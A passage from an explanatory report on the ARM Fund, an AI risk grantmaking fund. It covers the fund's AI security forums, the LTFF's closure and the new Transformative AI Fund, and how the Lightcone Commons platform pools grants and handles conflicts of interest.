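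The fund returned to Las Vegas in August 2025 with ERA, which runs research fellowships. According to its schedule, the AI Security Forum (2025) had room for about 200 people and included practical workshops on testing AI systems' hacking abilities, as well as talks by security staff from Anthropic and Meta. Parikh gave the opening remarks and interviewed Dan Lahav, co-author of a report on protecting model weights, about founding a new field.

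These events show that the fund could attract senior people to a neglected subject, but it is harder to know whether the events improved security. FAR.AI's account of the Paris forum includes detailed descriptions of the talks but no information on whether anyone changed jobs, started a project or fixed a weakness as a result. The ARM Fund's contribution is also unclear. It may have paid some of the costs or only provided Parikh's time, so the forums cannot simply be counted as grants.

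Parikh also helped to organise a forum in Washington in June 2026. For that event, the AI Security Forum describes itself as a project of Hack Club, a non-profit that was already its legal sponsor, and does not mention the ARM Fund. The fund may have stopped taking part, or it may have taken part without being credited.

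## What its managers say, and what changed in 2026

A reader of an effective altruism forum asked how the ARM Fund differed from the LTFF, since the two overlapped so much in people and scope. Parikh replied that the main difference so far was active grantmaking, such as the security forums. The LTFF mostly waited for applications and made decisions more democratically. This was probably in 2024 or 2025, because the ARM Fund had already begun its security work and both funds were still running.

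The team had created the ARM Fund for donors outside effective altruism. A supporter of the movement could recommend it to a friend in technology who worried about AI but was unwilling or unable to investigate individual projects. The team expected the fund's grantmakers and advisers to care "moderately less" than the LTFF about the exact difference between catastrophe and extinction. They would still not pass off AI's more immediate problems as catastrophic risks.

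The team admitted that the fund was still working out its identity. Parikh thought it had not yet reached "product market fit", a startup term for offering something that enough customers want. It had done a few things reasonably well, but he did not think it had a "scalable product", meaning work it could repeat with much more money. Active grantmaking might become one, but so far the fund had taken up such projects only as opportunities arose.

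At the time, the two funds had roughly the same staff. The team expected this to change within months, though it made no commitment, and wanted the funds to eventually become two fairly separate organisations. In July 2026 Parikh was still running both, and the funds separated only when the LTFF closed.

### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF's managers announced the fund's closure on 11 August 2026. The same day, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) in its place, as EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* records. Parikh explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but warned that the other managers might not share all his reasons.

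One reason was that the LTFF had become less necessary. When the LTFF began in 2017, few others funded AI safety, but by 2026 several grantmakers had large programmes for technical research, policy, field-building and people changing careers. Much more money may be coming. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings.

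Many people in the field think it needs more grantmakers to handle this money. Parikh doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought it mattered more whether people could notice important ideas that others had overlooked and act on them decisively. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this, partly because their past commitments made it hard to change direction quickly.

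The managers also had other things to do that seemed more valuable than making grants directly. Parikh gave the example of Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders assess the same applications and share the cost of grants.

Parikh's remaining complaint was about CEA, the LTFF's legal home since the merger. Many of the grants that most excited him went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to politics. These took disproportionate time and exposed CEA to legal and reputational risk. Over time, he found that CEA's caution was shaping which grants he would consider. He thought the caution was reasonable but didn't want to work within it. TAIF can still make such grants, and he understood that CEA was trying to make them easier.

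The managers who continue through the ARM Fund may have more freedom, since CEA did not list it among its own funds. But any charity that holds the ARM Fund's money must obey charity law and might be just as cautious about unusual grants.

The managers did not give the LTFF's name to the TAIF team. Parikh thought that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should therefore earn its own reputation. By the same reasoning, the ARM Fund may present LTFF grants as evidence of its own judgement only if the people who chose them still make its decisions. A prospective donor would therefore want to know which managers stayed.

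The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within its remit, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and gave TAIF the remaining $0.9 million or so to get started.

### The opposite bet at EA Funds

TAIF depends on full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and in August EA Funds was hiring a full-time grantmaker to work with him. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* named EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund as the model. That fund had raised a lot of money after Karolina Sarek became its full-time leader and hired a team. This is some evidence that full-time staff help a fund grow, but it doesn't show whether they make better decisions, which was Parikh's worry.

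EA Funds expects the field to run short of organisations before it runs short of money. Starting an organisation usually means months of uncertain fundraising, and a potential founder may take a safe job instead. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens, but many large funders do not make grants that small. TAIF's grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

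TAIF is always open to applications. Its team points out that funders who decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it will miss projects they never thought of. This is a fair criticism of active grantmaking, although EA Funds did not direct it at the ARM Fund. But a fund that only waits for applications can do little about a problem that nobody has applied to work on. AI security may have been such a problem, since most people with the right skills worked in another field.

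The two funds also differ in how much they have promised to publish. TAIF has committed to quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, that break down spending by subject and grant size and explain representative grants. When a recipient needs privacy, TAIF will leave the grant out of its public database but include it in the totals. The ARM Fund could do the same, which would let it publish overall figures while keeping security work confidential.

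TAIF has not yet shown that its approach works. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists it as a fund donors can support through Giving What We Can's platform, but the charity has not evaluated it and so does not recommend it.

### How Lightcone Commons works

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year may take part, including existing funds. The platform uses the S-Process, a method for turning several people's priorities into one set of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants had already used the S-Process to distribute more than $100 million.

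Lightcone Commons explains the need for such a method by comparing donors with investors. Investors want to back a good company early because they get a larger share of it for each dollar. Donors would rather go last, because if someone else pays for a popular project, they have more money left for the things that only they care about.

A round begins with a short application. Lightcone's staff initially rate it from one to five stars, and then evaluators chosen by Habryka or the funders decide whether to examine it. Each evaluator submits a funding order, which sets out how they would spend the money if they were the only funder. An evaluator might give the first $80,000 to one project, then switch to another because further money would do more good there.

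Funders can submit a funding order for projects too, or they can defer to evaluators. For example, a funder who trusts one evaluator, Ana, more than another, Ben, could assign the first $1 million to Ana. The funder could then divide the next million between them, once Ana's remaining recommendations seem no better than Ben's. Ana's and Ben's funding orders would determine which projects received the money.

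Habryka suggests in *Lightcone Commons* that funders spend about 10 hours getting to know unfamiliar evaluators, or about 50 if they want to choose projects themselves. A fund can also keep its existing decision process and enter the results. The ARM Fund's managers could start from their scores of −5 to +5, but they would also have to decide how much to give each project before the next one became a better use of money.

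When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. In a hypothetical example, a large funder has $10 million and the ARM Fund has $2 million. The large funder wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while the ARM Fund wants it to receive up to $150,000. The ARM Fund pays 2/12 of the first $100,000 and all of the remaining $50,000.

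| Part of the grant | Large funder pays | ARM Fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $83,333 | $16,667 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $83,333 | $66,667 |

The ARM Fund could save $16,667 by hiding its interest in the project until the large funder had committed the full $100,000, because it would then pay only the last $50,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and one of the platform's evaluators, acknowledged in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people could game the system to some extent, but thought it would be obvious when they did. The platform also lets every funder respond when another changes its budget or priorities. The round ends only when all of them approve their final grants, and they then have two months to pay. Habryka will bar any funder who misses that deadline from future rounds.

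If the ARM Fund's managers thought a project would speed up dangerous AI development, they could argue against it and decline to fund it, but like any other funder, they could not veto a grant from someone else.

Evaluators have limited time. Mowshowitz also helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, when there were more than 200 applications even after an initial filter. Survival and Flourishing expected the job to take 30 hours, but Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators concentrate on subjects they know. This should improve their assessments, but an unusual project outside everyone's speciality might get little attention.

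One reader worried that applicants would wait between two and five months for a decision. Habryka replied that after the first round the average would be closer to two months, and hoped to reduce it to two or three weeks by holding monthly rounds in 2027. TAIF also wants to be fast, but has declined to name a response time until it is sure it can meet it.

For urgent projects, a funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $40,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the budget and the project receives the other $30,000. If the round awards nothing, the budget is normally not repaid. Habryka recommended this arrangement for active grantmaking, so it might suit the ARM Fund, although he expected few such grants in the first round.

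Lightcone Commons could help the ARM Fund find the scalable product that Parikh thought it lacked. The platform supplies applications, legal checks and payments, which a few part-time managers would struggle to handle for a much larger fund. But it gives wealthy donors less reason to use the ARM Fund, because they can join the platform and follow Parikh's recommendations there. The ARM Fund remains useful to smaller donors.

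### Conflicts of interest

Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates applications on it, and the ARM Fund's website lists him as a team member. Parikh, who leads the ARM Fund, also evaluates applications on Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Infrastructure owns the platform and appears to host the ARM Fund too. The ARM Fund's own people may therefore benefit from its decisions about whether to use Lightcone Commons and whose advice to follow there.

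Funders pay two fees on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. On $2 million of grants, Lightcone would receive $60,000 and the evaluators $40,000. Lightcone agreed to waive both fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Parikh did not mention a similar waiver for the ARM Fund. The fund may have negotiated one, since Habryka offers discounts to large funders and lets a fund waive the evaluator's fee when it follows its own staff's judgment. If the ARM Fund pays the fees, they should come from the money it raises separately for running costs, because it promises to spend other donations only on grants and payment processing.

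A reader of the closure announcement approved of the waiver but thought fees were a minor part of the problem. The field is so small that grantmakers will often be friends or former colleagues of the people they fund, and this could bias their decisions. The reader considered such conflicts inevitable and acceptable, provided everyone recognised them.

Funders on the platform are well placed to do so because they can see evaluators' funding orders and, in most cases, their reasoning. They can also ignore Habryka and Parikh and follow someone else. Donors to the ARM Fund do not have this access, so the fund would need to tell them which evaluators it had followed and whether those evaluators had ties to the recipients.

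Habryka also has influence beyond his own recommendations, because he selects many of the evaluators and his staff rate applications before anyone else sees them. One commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's personal preferences. This could happen, because evaluators don't have to read every application and may skip those with low ratings.

### The first round

Habryka expected funders to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. His tentative list in July totaled about $24.3 million, including $10 million from Jaan Tallinn if others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for many of Coefficient Giving's grants. The ARM Fund's expected $2 million was about 8% of the total. If everyone on the list had been equally keen to fund a $100,000 project, the ARM Fund would have paid about $8,000 of it.

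Habryka wrote that the ARM Fund and the LTFF focused almost exclusively on AI but were open to less direct ways of influencing its development. His examples included building the effective altruism and rationality communities and supporting voting reform in the United States. Such grants might well reduce AI risk, but they could surprise the donors the team created the ARM Fund for, who have no connection to effective altruism and may expect their money to fund safety research.

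By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons was advertising a report on the first round on its website and announcing that the round's grants had been settled. Searches found only a tentative figure of $2 million for the ARM Fund, and no grants traceable to the fund. Funders could change their budgets or withdraw until the round ended, so the fund may have given more or less than that, or nothing.

According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders may publish the grants they make through the platform, and evaluators may publish their funding orders with the amounts each project received. An evaluator's list could reveal a project that the ARM Fund had helped pay for, but would not necessarily show who had funded it.
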